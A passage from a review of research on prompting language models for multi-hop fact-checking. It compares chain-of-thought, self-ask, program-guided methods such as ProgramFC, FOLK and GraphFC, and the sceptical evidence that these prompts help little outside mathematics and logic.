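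They also removed parts of HiSS to see what each contributed on RAWFC. (They give the full method's score as 54.4 in this comparison, which matches its recall in the main results, not its F1.) The score fell by 1.5 points, or about three claims, without the split into sub-claims, and by 2.9 points without the probing questions. Without any searching it was 49.8, barely above the direct prompt. Letting the model decide when to search worked almost as well as searching every time, even though it was confident about 690 of its 934 questions and so searched for only about a quarter. Most of the gain on RAWFC therefore seems to depend on the search results, though the questions determined what the program searched for.

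HiSS did reduce the two failures it targeted, invented facts and omissions. In 40 wrong verdicts, Zhang and Gao found invented facts in 43 per cent with chain-of-thought and 5 per cent with HiSS. They found omissions in 60 per cent with chain-of-thought and 13 per cent with HiSS. At least four in five of HiSS's wrong verdicts therefore had some other cause.

### Errors that build up

More sub-questions also mean more chances for error. If a checker answers each of four sub-questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). To get all four right 90 per cent of the time, it would have to answer each one correctly more than 97 per cent of the time.

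Breaking a claim into questions affects verdicts on true and false claims differently, though, because a claim is true only if every part is true. Suppose the checker says "refuted" whenever it judges any part false. To reach the right verdict on a true claim with four parts, it must judge all four correctly, but it will correctly refute a claim with one false part if it judges any part false, even the wrong one.

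| Accuracy on each part | True claim labelled correctly | Claim with one false part labelled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 96% | 89% |
| 90% | 66% | 93% | 79% |
| 80% | 41% | 90% | 65% |
| 70% | 24% | 90% | 57% |

Splitting a claim pushes a checker towards "refuted", and the bias grows as its answers to the parts become less accurate. At 70 per cent accuracy on each part, its average accuracy on whole claims is not far above guessing. In practice, errors on different parts are rarely independent. A model that knows one fact about a famous person probably knows the others, which helps. But if it names the wrong director, it will then look up the wrong person's birthplace.

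The same arithmetic applies to a direct verdict, which depends on the same four facts even though the model doesn't write them down. The model may also fail to combine them. Suppose its accuracy on each part is 90 per cent, its compositionality gap is 40 per cent, and it guesses whenever it fails to combine the facts. Its direct verdicts would be right about 67 per cent of the time (0.6 × 79 + 0.4 × 50), against 79 per cent with splitting. With a gap of 18 per cent, like o4-mini's, the advantage of splitting shrinks from 12 points to about 5, and with no gap it disappears. A model that already combines facts well has little to gain from splitting unless the questions also improve the answers.

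Splitting a claim can also improve accuracy on each part. A question about one fact is often a better search query than the whole claim, and the answers it retrieves may be more accurate than the model's memory. For a four-part claim, raising accuracy on each part from 90 to 98 per cent would raise the chance of getting all four right from 66 to 92 per cent. Splitting also suits claims with a detail that is easy to overlook.

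Breaking a claim into questions can hurt when a model doesn't need the intermediate answer. Meng and colleagues tested Gemma 3 on questions in Chinese, with at least one document in another language. In 33 per cent of the cases where the model answered correctly, it got the first sub-question wrong when they asked it separately. The figure was 7 per cent when everything was in English. A prompt that makes the model commit to its first answer could cause it to get some of these questions wrong.

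A model that asks good questions and searches well must still put the answers together. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models that searched step by step for answers to multi-hop science questions. On average, in 87.3 per cent of the wrong answers, the search had found the right evidence for the final answer, but the model failed to use it correctly.

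## The view that a program or logical formula should direct the check

A model can have all the right facts and still combine them wrongly. Self-ask and HiSS have the model combine them in prose, but supporters of program-guided prompting want to use a formal plan, carried out one line at a time.

Supporters of this view argue that the longer a chain of thought grows, the more opportunities the model has to forget part of the claim, confuse two people or reach a conclusion that contradicts its own steps. Pan and colleagues suggest this is why, in their closed-book test, chain-of-thought beat their programs on two-hop claims but lost on three-hop and four-hop ones. The programs led by only about a point or less on the longer claims, so the case for them depends mainly on the tests with gold evidence.

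### ProgramFC: a program for each claim

Pan and colleagues call their system ProgramFC. It divides the work between two language models. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, reads the claim and writes a program. FLAN-T5 then handles the individual steps. A program can use three functions:

- **Question** takes a question and returns a short answer.
- **Verify** takes a simple statement and returns true or false.
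- **Predict** takes a logical expression made with "and", "or" and "not", and returns the verdict.

The prompt describes these functions and shows them at work in its example programs. Here is the one for the claim about James Cameron and the director of Interstellar:

| Line | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fact_1 = Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada.")` | FLAN-T5 judges the statement | True |
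| `Answer_1 = Question("Who is the director of the film Interstellar?")` | FLAN-T5 answers the question | Christopher Nolan |
| `fact_2 = Verify("{Answer_1} was born in Canada.")` | The interpreter inserts Nolan's name, then FLAN-T5 judges the statement | False |
| `label = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2)` | The interpreter works out "true and false" | False, so refuted |

The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the lines in order and stores each result under the name on the left. In the third line, it copies a name from one place to another, which makes the connection that language models often miss. Neither model judges the whole claim, because Codex plans without seeing any evidence and FLAN-T5 handles one short question or statement at a time.

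This design makes the verdict easier to trace than a chain of thought does. The interpreter computes the verdict only from the stored results, so a reader who disagrees can look for the faulty line. The individual steps are still opaque, because FLAN-T5 returns "true" or "false" without giving a reason.

### How much the plan added

To measure the effect of the plan, Pan and colleagues also had FLAN-T5 and Codex each judge the whole claim in one step, using the same gold evidence. The scores are macro-F1, and ProgramFC's are for a single program per claim, without the vote over five programs.

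| Claims | Number | FLAN-T5 in one step | Codex in one step | ProgramFC | Gain over FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two hops | 1,126 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 0.4 |
| HoVer, three hops | 1,835 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 0.5 |
| HoVer, four hops | 1,039 | 58.1 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 7.6 |
| FEVEROUS, sentences only | 2,962 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 91.8 | 1.0 |

The plan made almost no difference on claims with fewer than four hops. The gain on two-hop claims was 0.4 points, or about five claims. The 7.6-point gain on four-hop claims is too large to be luck, and it fits the argument that a plan matters most when a chain is long.

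But much of that gain may come from Codex. On four-hop claims, Codex scored 5.4 points more than FLAN-T5 when each judged the claim in one step, so adding Codex to the system in any role might have helped. ProgramFC beat Codex alone by 2.2 points on these claims, a difference that could be chance with 1,039 claims, and Codex alone was slightly ahead on three-hop claims. The results show that a stronger model's plan helps a weaker model, but they are much weaker evidence that planning beats giving the stronger model the whole claim.

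Tests with smaller models also support this view. Pan and colleagues ran FLAN-T5 in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, with Codex writing the plans. Scores fell steeply as the model shrank when it had no plan, but much less when it had one. On four-hop claims, the smallest version following a plan did about as well as the largest version judging the claim in one step, although the largest has 137 times as many parameters. A plan breaks the claim into simple questions, such as "Who directed Interstellar?", that a very small model can answer from a supplied document.

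### When the plan is wrong

An interpreter executes every line of a program as written, even when the plan is bad. Pan and colleagues had people identify the cause of each error in 300 claims that ProgramFC got wrong, 100 for each number of hops.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | 29% | 38% | 77% |
| – wrong structure | 19% | 13% | 57% |
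| – wrong or missing name or variable | 8% | 20% | 18% |
| – wrong function | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Correct program, wrong answer at some step | 71% | 62% | 23% |

None of the 300 programs had syntax errors, so the interpreter could run them all, but some had semantic errors. One claim says that Emery is a ghost town in the same state as the Edison Local School District and is near the city close to the Ohio Turnpike. Codex wrote one line to find a city near Emery, another to find the city near the turnpike, and a third to check whether those two cities are near each other. The third line should have checked whether Emery itself is near the turnpike city. The mistake is easy to see in the program, which supports the argument that programs help people find errors.

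These percentages cover only the wrong verdicts. If macro-F1 is a fair stand-in for accuracy, ProgramFC got roughly 33 per cent of four-hop claims wrong with gold evidence and 42 per cent open-book. It therefore had both a faulty program and a wrong verdict on somewhere between a quarter and a third of all four-hop claims, compared with 7 to 9 per cent of two-hop claims. So long claims cause trouble for programs too, but earlier, when the model writes the program. Some faulty programs probably also reached the right verdict by luck, particularly on false claims, where one failed check is enough to reject the claim.

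The test claims also made planning easier than it would be in practice. In HoVer and FEVEROUS, the wording of a claim usually shows the steps needed to check it. For example, "the director of the film Interstellar" leads directly to the question of who directed it. Many real claims are less explicit, such as Pan and colleagues' example "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". A checker has to realise that this claim depends on dates, though it mentions none, then find out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, and compare them. In preliminary experiments on claims like this, Codex struggled to write a correct program.

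### FOLK: a claim as a logical formula

Wang and Shu use logic in place of a program. Their method, FOLK, has GPT-3.5 translate the claim into first-order logic, a notation for statements about things and the relations between them. Each basic statement is a predicate, such as "Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal)", which means that Kondlo won a silver medal. FOLK joins the predicates with "and", so the claim counts as supported only if every predicate is true.

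The worked example is the claim that Kondlo, a South African draughts player, won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, an event inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011.

1. GPT-3.5 writes two predicates, one for the medal and one for the inauguration, each with a note in plain English on what to verify.
2. It turns each predicate into a question. One is about what Kondlo won at the games, and the other is about when and where the inauguration took place.
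3. The system sends the questions to Google and takes the top result for each. The first result confirms the silver medal. The second gives December 2011 for the inauguration in Beijing.
4. GPT-3.5 compares each predicate with its answer. The first is true, and the second is false because the month is wrong.
5. "True and false" is false, so GPT-3.5 labels the claim "not supported" and writes a short explanation.

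GPT-3.5 does everything here except the search. No separate software evaluates the formula, so FOLK is closer to a chain of thought in logical notation than to ProgramFC. The Kondlo example also contains the kind of mistake that formal plans are supposed to prevent. The final explanation dates the inauguration to December 2012, although the search result and the model's own reasoning both have December 2011. The verdict is still right, since neither date is July 2011, but a fact-checker who copied the explanation would publish the wrong date.

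Readers nevertheless preferred FOLK's explanations. Wang and Shu had three computer science graduate students rank explanations from FOLK, chain-of-thought and self-ask for 30 FEVEROUS claims, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed. FOLK's average rank for logical soundness was 1.07, against 1.28 for chain-of-thought and 1.25 for self-ask. Its average rank for readability was 1.27, against 1.68 and 1.67. FOLK also ranked best on covering the important points, but the annotators agreed less about that. The sample is small, and readers can find an explanation sound even when it doesn't help them catch a wrong verdict.

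Wang and Shu compared FOLK with ProgramFC in six tests of 100 claims each, and FOLK scored higher in five. Like Pan and colleagues, they acknowledge a weakness in their claims, which are artificial and worded in a way that shows how to split them.

### GraphFC: keeping track of unknown people and places

Splitting a claim into separate sentences can break the links between them. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a school was founded by Christopher's daughter and had Christopher's sister Kathleen as its principal. In the evidence, Christopher's daughter Elizabeth founded St Hugh's College, while Kathleen was principal of Somerville. A checker that checks each half separately can find a school that fits each one and miss that they are different schools.

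Their method, GraphFC, turns the claim into triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It gives every unknown person or thing a placeholder, such as x₁ for the founder and x₂ for the school, and uses the same placeholder wherever that person or thing appears. It then checks the triplets with the fewest unknowns first:

1. *Kathleen, sister of, Christopher* has no unknowns. The evidence confirms it.
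2. *x₁, daughter of, Christopher* has one. The evidence gives Elizabeth, and the system writes her name in place of x₁ in the remaining triplets.
3. *Kathleen, principal of, x₂* also has one. The evidence gives Somerville.
4. *x₁, founder of, x₂* began with two unknowns but now reads *Elizabeth, founder of, Somerville*. The evidence has her founding St Hugh's, so this triplet fails and the claim is refuted.

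GraphFC stops as soon as a triplet fails. Splitting a claim into sentences can also lead a method to reject a true claim. For example, it is true that the producer of the album *Arabia Mountain* co-wrote a song that Lily Allen sang. A method that split this claim into sentences had to check whether "the man" produced the album, without knowing which man, and answered "false". GraphFC identified the song as "Littlest Things" and the producer as Mark Ronson, then confirmed that Ronson co-wrote it.

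Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 in three ways with gold evidence: with a direct prompt, with a prompt that splits the claim into sentences, and with GraphFC. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Claims | Direct prompt | Split into sentences | GraphFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two hops | 73.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| HoVer, three hops | 65.1 | 66.3 | 70.4 |
| HoVer, four hops | 59.0 | 60.9 | 71.4 |
| FEVEROUS, sentences only | 88.4 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
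| SciFact | 73.3 | 81.6 | 87.4 |

This comparison is better evidence for the value of structure than the ProgramFC one because it used the same model throughout. Plain splitting changed the scores on the Wikipedia claims by less than 3 points in either direction. GraphFC scored 12.4 points higher than the direct prompt on four-hop claims and between 4 and 6 points higher on the other Wikipedia claims. The comparison is imperfect because GraphFC had ten worked examples for building its graphs and the direct prompt had none. GraphFC also turns the evidence into triplets, which removes irrelevant text, and scores fell when Huang and colleagues removed that step. Scores also fell when the system checked the triplets in parallel instead of in order, especially on four-hop claims.

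With open-book evidence, the gain on four-hop claims looks even larger, from a macro-F1 of 46.9 to 67.5. But the lower score probably means that GPT-3.5 favoured one label with the direct prompt, so that baseline was easy to beat.

GraphFC needs a strong model mainly for planning, as ProgramFC does. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with the much weaker Mistral-7B throughout, the score on two-hop claims dropped from 77.9 to 65.8. It dropped only to 75.3 when they used Mistral-7B just for matching complete triplets against the evidence, and to 76.0 when they used it just for filling in unknowns.

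### Later programs, and a rival without any

ProgramFC depends on example programs that people write by hand. *BOOST* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) automates this, starting from 40 labelled claims and written advice on how to split a claim and search for evidence. GPT-4o criticises the programs that a smaller model has written, using a record of what each line returned, and then revises the advice. The smaller model writes new example programs, and the system keeps the set that scores best on the 40 claims. BOOST also separates searching from answering. ProgramFC always uses the question as the search query, whereas a BOOST program can search for a string of names and dates and pass the results to a later step. Fewer than 1 per cent of the programs failed to run.

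Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, argue instead for dropping the plan, because splitting a claim adds errors of its own. In one of their examples, a checker that splits claims wrongly links an actor who starred in the film *East/West* to an unrelated man called John Hanson. Their system, RRC, searches for each name in the claim and has a language model condense the results into one paragraph. The model then judges the whole claim against that paragraph, and checks again if its confidence is low.

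Both teams reran ProgramFC and FOLK with the same model as their own system. Here are the open-book macro-F1 scores on HoVer:

| Test | Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | ProgramFC | 70.5 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| | FOLK | 62.9 | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| | Splitting into independent sub-claims | 71.6 | 58.7 | 49.6 |
| | BOOST | 75.4 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
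| Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder | ProgramFC | 69.8 | 60.3 | 56.4 |
| | FOLK | 71.8 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| | RRC | 69.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |

The results of the first test fit the case for programs. Splitting claims into independent parts did slightly better than ProgramFC on two-hop claims but 6 points worse on four-hop claims, where one part often depends on the answer to another. BOOST led ProgramFC by nearly 5 points on two-hop and three-hop claims but by only 1 point on four-hop claims.

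The second test is harder for supporters to explain. RRC scored slightly lower than ProgramFC on two-hop claims but higher on three-hop and four-hop claims, where an explicit plan should help most. Sun and colleagues attribute the two-hop result to simpler claims being easier to split. RRC's advantage seems to come mainly from condensing the evidence. Without that step, it scored 60.3 on three-hop claims and 57.5 on four-hop, close to ProgramFC.

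ProgramFC's scores have hardly changed since 2023. With a single program, it originally scored 59.2 on open-book four-hop claims. It scored lower with both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder, and a rerun in *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) with a different search method scored 54.0. Search is one likely limit, even if better models write better plans and answer each step more accurately. In the test by Hu and colleagues, ProgramFC's searches found under a quarter of the gold evidence for four-hop claims.

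Whether FOLK beats ProgramFC also varies from test to test. FOLK was about 8 points behind on two-hop claims with GPT-4o-mini and 2 points ahead with DeepSeek-Coder. Because reruns differ this much, it is risky to rank the two methods on any single result.

### When more structure hurts

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, provide evidence on both sides. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, on HoVer and on EX-FEVER, a set of two-hop and three-hop claims. ProgramFC was more accurate than a direct prompt at every number of hops, with gains on HoVer of 8.5 points at two hops, 5.3 at three and 11.2 at four. But in the GPT-3.5 results they took from other work, direct prediction from retrieved evidence led at every hop count. On four-hop claims it scored 59.6 per cent, compared with 55.2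 for FOLK and 52.6 for ProgramFC.

The baselines may explain the contradiction. With a direct prompt, Qwen3-8B got only 48.3 per cent of four-hop claims right, which is no better than chance. Almost any method that made it use the evidence would have improved on that. The GPT-3.5 baseline was much stronger, and structured prompting scored below it.

Bu and colleagues also tried prompting models to lay out their reasoning as a network in which each conclusion named the evidence or earlier conclusions behind it. Average accuracy fell for all three models they tested, from 58.6 to 53.4 per cent for Qwen3-14B. A strict format can use up effort the model needs to check the claim, and a small model may follow the format badly. The structured approach beat the direct prompt only after they had trained the model to use it.

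They also counted the pieces of evidence and intermediate conclusions that a larger Qwen3 model wrote for EX-FEVER claims, and found that accuracy rose with the length of the chain up to a moderate length and then fell. Drift in long chains would produce this pattern, which appeared here even though the reasoning already had a formal structure. But models probably also write longer chains for harder claims, so the difficulty of the claims, rather than the length of the chains, may cause the errors.

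### Checking against a database of facts

Programs seem most natural when the evidence is structured, as in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets such as a city, the relation "country" and the country's name. In *Fact Verification on Knowledge Graph via Programmatic Graph Reasoning*, Hao and Wu (2025) have a language model write programs that query DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. The programs use three functions. SEARCH fills the gap in an incomplete triplet, MATCH checks whether a complete triplet is in the graph, and VERIFY combines the results.

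One claim is that Agra Airport is in a country whose leader is not Narendra Modi. The program searches for the country that contains the airport, checks that country against the triplet with Modi as leader, and negates the result with the word "not" in its last line. Because the negation is written into the program, the model can't drop it partway through a paragraph of reasoning. The method correctly judged 86.8 per cent of 9,041 test claims from the FactKG dataset.

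That was the best result in their comparison, but a plain trained classifier has since done better. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, reached 92.7 per cent on FactKG with BERT, a language model from 2018, after training it on the dataset and giving it the relevant triplets as text. A system using 29 hand-made features of the graph reached 66.5 per cent. The program method still has the advantage of needing a handful of examples rather than the large training set BERT requires.

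Logic with only "and", "or" and "not" also has trouble with claims that count or compare, such as that one river is longer than another or that a band released at least five albums. *Extending First-Order Logic for Factual Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Hao and Wu, 2026) added comparison and counting to the formulas and built a dataset of 43,821 claims, each with its formula. Earlier methods scored lower on the claims that needed these additions.

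### Logically valid but misleading

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that even a perfect plan with perfect answers can give the wrong verdict, because people read more into a sentence than its logical content. They consider the claim that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. A reader takes this to mean that the fight came first and probably caused the decision. A checker that splits the claim at "and" verifies both parts and labels the claim "supported", even if John had decided weeks before the fight.

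The word "or" causes similar trouble. Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs on France will rise by 10 per cent. It follows logically that tariffs on France or on some other European country will rise by 10 per cent, because an "or" statement is true if either half is true. Most readers would take this to mean that other countries might face the increase, which nothing in the evidence supports.

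Chan and colleagues propose using language models to cover what formal logic misses. A model would list the conclusions that a typical reader would draw from a claim, the system would check those too, and the claim would lose credit for each one that failed. This gives up some of the rigor that attracted people to formulas, because the model could invent conclusions that no reader would draw.

They wrote their examples by hand and ran no experiment, so it isn't clear how often real claims mislead in this way. HoVer scores are unlikely to show the problem, because most claims in the dataset join plain facts about people, places and works, and a checker can usually split them at "and" without losing any meaning. The problem is more likely to appear in political claims, since a speaker can choose true statements for what listeners will infer from them.

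## The view that these prompts help little outside mathematics and logic

Sceptics argue that most claims take very little reasoning to check, whereas the case for all three prompts assumes that checking a claim is a reasoning problem. Checking whether the director of Interstellar was born in Canada takes two facts and one trivial inference, and a model that has a fact wrong is unlikely to correct it by writing more. They think chain-of-thought became famous for its results in mathematics, and researchers then applied it to tasks where it does little.

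### A hundred papers and fourteen models

The best evidence for this view comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. They went through 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought with a direct prompt on the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons. If a paper had tried several wordings, they used the best chain-of-thought prompt and the best direct prompt. They left out self-consistency, systems that use outside tools, and models with extra training in chain-of-thought.

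Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking where objects end up), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score across these three kinds of task was 45.5 without chain-of-thought and 56.9 with it. On all other tasks, including multi-hop questions and fact verification, the averages were 56.1 and 56.8. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because chain-of-thought uses more computation. They argue that a fair test would give the direct prompt the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

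Many of the large gains outside the three categories came on tasks that involved hidden mathematics or logic. For instance, a spatial task about following directions depends on counting steps. Another large gain came on a set of questions about moral scenarios. Each question asks two independent things, so the model has to answer both and combine the results. A claim with two parts has the same structure, so this gain matters more for fact-checking than the others.

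Published results may flatter chain-of-thought, since researchers have more reason to report a method that works. Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own tests, on 20 datasets and 14 models, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average accuracies:

| Kind of task | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
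| Symbolic and logical | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

Even the 4.2-point gain on knowledge was mostly due to mathematics. It came largely from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a harder version of it. Sprague and colleagues found that questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer accounted for as much as 95 per cent of the gain on MMLU.

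MuSiQue was the dataset most like multi-hop fact-checking. Its questions need several facts and have short written answers, so a model can't score well by guessing between two labels. The 14 models averaged 63.5 with a direct prompt and 62.4 with chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score by 3.4 points and lowered Qwen 2 72B's by 12.7. Without Qwen, the two averages are almost equal.

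The result doesn't seem to depend on the wording of the prompt. Four common versions of the chain-of-thought instruction gave similar scores on Llama 3.1 8B, and mostly the same datasets gained when the prompt included worked examples. Outside mathematics and symbolic tasks, 59 of 182 pairings of model and dataset showed a statistically significant gain, 26 of them on the two versions of MMLU.

### Planning and carrying out the plan

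Sprague and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting a problem into planning and execution. In one of their examples, a school maths problem, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20 per cent. Planning means working out that the true number times 1.2 is 48, and execution means dividing 48 by 1.2 to get 40.

To see which part chain-of-thought helps with, they had models write a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic. They then tried three ways of getting from the plan to the answer:

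1. The model gave the answer straight after the plan.
2. The model worked through the plan step by step in writing.
3. Ordinary software ran the plan. For mathematics this was a Python interpreter, and for logic it was a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas.

Most of the gain over a direct prompt came from working through the steps in writing, especially in mathematics, rather than from having a plan. But software carried out the steps better than the model in most of the tests. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. Writing out the steps adds little when a problem has no formal plan, and it's better to use software to run the plan when there is one.

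This is awkward for program-guided fact-checking, which already uses software to carry out the plan. In ProgramFC's program for the Interstellar claim, the only formal work is copying Nolan's name into the next line and evaluating "true and false", which a language model rarely needs help with. The hard parts are finding out who directed the film and where he was born, and an interpreter can't do either. Sprague and colleagues make a similar point about the yes/no questions in StrategyQA, saying that chain-of-thought gains little because the questions' several steps are easy to carry out.

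If the sceptics are right, programs should help most with claims that involve sums, counts, dates or comparisons, and least with chains of plain facts. ProgramFC's gains of about half a point on two-hop and three-hop claims fit this. GraphFC's 12.4-point gain on four-hop claims fits less well, because its checks contain no arithmetic and it used the same model as the direct prompt. A formal plan may help there because the model has to keep track of which unknown person is which over four hops. The sceptics argue that written steps help when a problem takes a lot of tracing, which could cover this case, but they don't specify how much tracing is needed.

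### Checking answers that a program can check

Fact-checking means judging someone else's answer, and a prompt might help with judging even if it doesn't help with solving. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of proposed solutions to puzzles, choosing ones where a simple program can always tell whether a solution is correct.

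In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 7, 9 and 11, one proposal was (11 − 7) × (9 − 1), which is 32, so the judge should reject it. In graph colouring, the player colours each point in a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player lists moves that rearrange blocks into a given stack, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised. The last column of the table shows the score of a judge that rejects everything.

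| Puzzle | Proposals | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 4,100 | 87.0 | 98.8 | 74.9 |
| Graph colouring | 500 | 72.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Blocksworld | 500 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 69.0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 500 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 79.4 |

(The Blocksworld accuracies don't match the counts of errors printed beside them, which imply 82.4 and 87.4. The gain is five or six points either way.)

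The Game of 24 is the clear success, and it is the puzzle where checking takes only a little arithmetic. Reasoning took 17 times as many output tokens there. On graph colouring, GPT-4 with reasoning did barely better than rejecting everything. It still rejected 71 of the 118 correct colourings, down from 113 without reasoning. A patient person can easily check a colouring by going through the links one at a time, but GPT-4's criticisms often named links that weren't in the network. So a task can be entirely formal and still gain little from chain-of-thought, perhaps because a long list of small comparisons gives the model many chances to misread one.

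Stechly and colleagues also let GPT-4 propose a solution, judge it and try again, up to 15 times. On 100 Game of 24 problems, it solved 3 when it judged without reasoning, 32 when it judged with reasoning and 38 when a program judged instead. On graph colouring, the figures were 2, 0 and 37. These results support Sprague and colleagues' advice to use a program wherever one can do the task. Fact-checkers can rarely follow that advice, because no program can work out from a claim alone whether it is true.

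### Claims judged from evidence

Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, tested the prompts on 500 claims from each of three datasets that pair claims with evidence. VitaminC has claims about Wikipedia revisions, usually with one sentence of evidence. CLIMATE-FEVER has real claims about climate change with evidence from Wikipedia, and PHEMEPlus has rumours from social media with evidence from news articles. The last two average between seven and eight sentences of evidence per claim. The researchers excluded claims without a clear verdict, leaving only those labelled "supported" or "refuted".

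They also had PhD students mark the kind of reasoning each claim needs. Deductive reasoning draws a conclusion that follows from the evidence. In one example, the claim is that 148 passengers and crew died when a Germanwings plane crashed in the French Alps. The evidence lists 144 passengers and six crew killed, 150 in total, so the claim is refuted. Abductive reasoning picks the most plausible conclusion when the evidence is incomplete. Another claim is that recent climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal, but the evidence describes only the seasons on Neptune. It is labelled "supported" on the grounds that Pluto is near Neptune and probably behaves in a similar way.

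These are macro-F1 scores for a direct prompt and for two forms of chain-of-thought:

| Claims | Model | Direct prompt | "Think step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Claude 3 Sonnet | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| | GPT-4 | 86 | 88 | 89 |
| | GPT-4o | 88 | 89 | 89 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | Claude 3 Sonnet | 80 | 70 | 73 |
| | GPT-4 | 87 | 77 | 82 |
| | GPT-4o | 84 | 78 | 78 |
| PHEMEPlus | Claude 3 Sonnet | 73 | 73 | 73 |
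| | GPT-4 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| | GPT-4o | 72 | 74 | 75 |

Chain-of-thought helped slightly on VitaminC, where the claims are simplest, and hurt every model on CLIMATE-FEVER. The losses there are too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 got 56 of the 500 claims wrong with the direct prompt and 116 wrong when told to think step by step.

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues write that chain-of-thought was also detrimental on PHEMEPlus, but Claude's macro-F1 score stayed the same and the other two models gained 2 to 4 points. The harm was in the abductive claims. PHEMEPlus has only 36 of these, and the models got between one and four more of them wrong when told to think step by step.

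The 102 abductive claims also accounted for most of the increase in errors on CLIMATE-FEVER. GPT-4's errors rose from 21 to 59 on those claims and from 35 to 57 on the 398 deductive claims. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues found that the models tended to avoid committing to a verdict when the evidence was incomplete, and that their written reasoning was often assertive where it should have been tentative.

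The labels may account for part of this. Of the 102 abductive claims in CLIMATE-FEVER, 88 are labelled "supported". A model that spells out its reasoning on the Pluto claim is likely to find that the evidence never mentions Pluto. It can't answer "not enough information", so it may well choose "refuted" and be marked wrong, though many fact-checkers would call that careful reading. Some of the other labels are also debatable. One VitaminC claim places Peking University in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, and the evidence places it in Beijing. The label is "refuted", but all the models answered "supported", which seems right because Beijing is in China.

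Even so, the CLIMATE-FEVER scores are a problem for supporters of chain-of-thought prompting. If the prompt makes a model stricter about evidence, its effect on accuracy depends on how strict the labels are, and a user who adopts it to improve the model's reasoning also gets the change in strictness.

### Claims in six languages, without evidence

Sceptics would expect chain-of-thought to help least in the closed-book setting. In *Multilingual Fact-Checking using LLMs*, Singhal, Law and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 500 real claims in each of Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Tamil, half of them true. Their chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason step by step in English. Models sometimes answered inconclusively, which counted as wrong.

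The table gives averages over the five languages. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how often the models were right when they gave a verdict.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Inconclusive, direct | Inconclusive, chain-of-thought | Right when it gave a verdict, direct | Right when it gave a verdict, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
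| GPT-4o | 55 | 57 | 9 | 6 | 60 | 61 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 47 | 50 | 23 | 13 | 61 | 58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54 | 47 | 10 | 19 | 59 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 42 | 12 | 20 | 56 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 | 41 | 15 | 29 | 59 | 57 |

Chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of two models slightly and lowered that of the other three by 7 to 10 points. These changes came mostly from how often the models gave a verdict. When they gave one, they were about as likely to be right with either prompt, or a little less likely with chain-of-thought. This fits the sceptics' account well, because the prompt seems to have affected how often the models answered much more than their ability to judge claims.

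Singhal and colleagues also asked the models for each direct answer three times and took the most common one, which is close to the fairer comparison that Sprague and colleagues call for. The most common answer scored higher than a single chain of thought for four of the models and about the same for GPT-4o.

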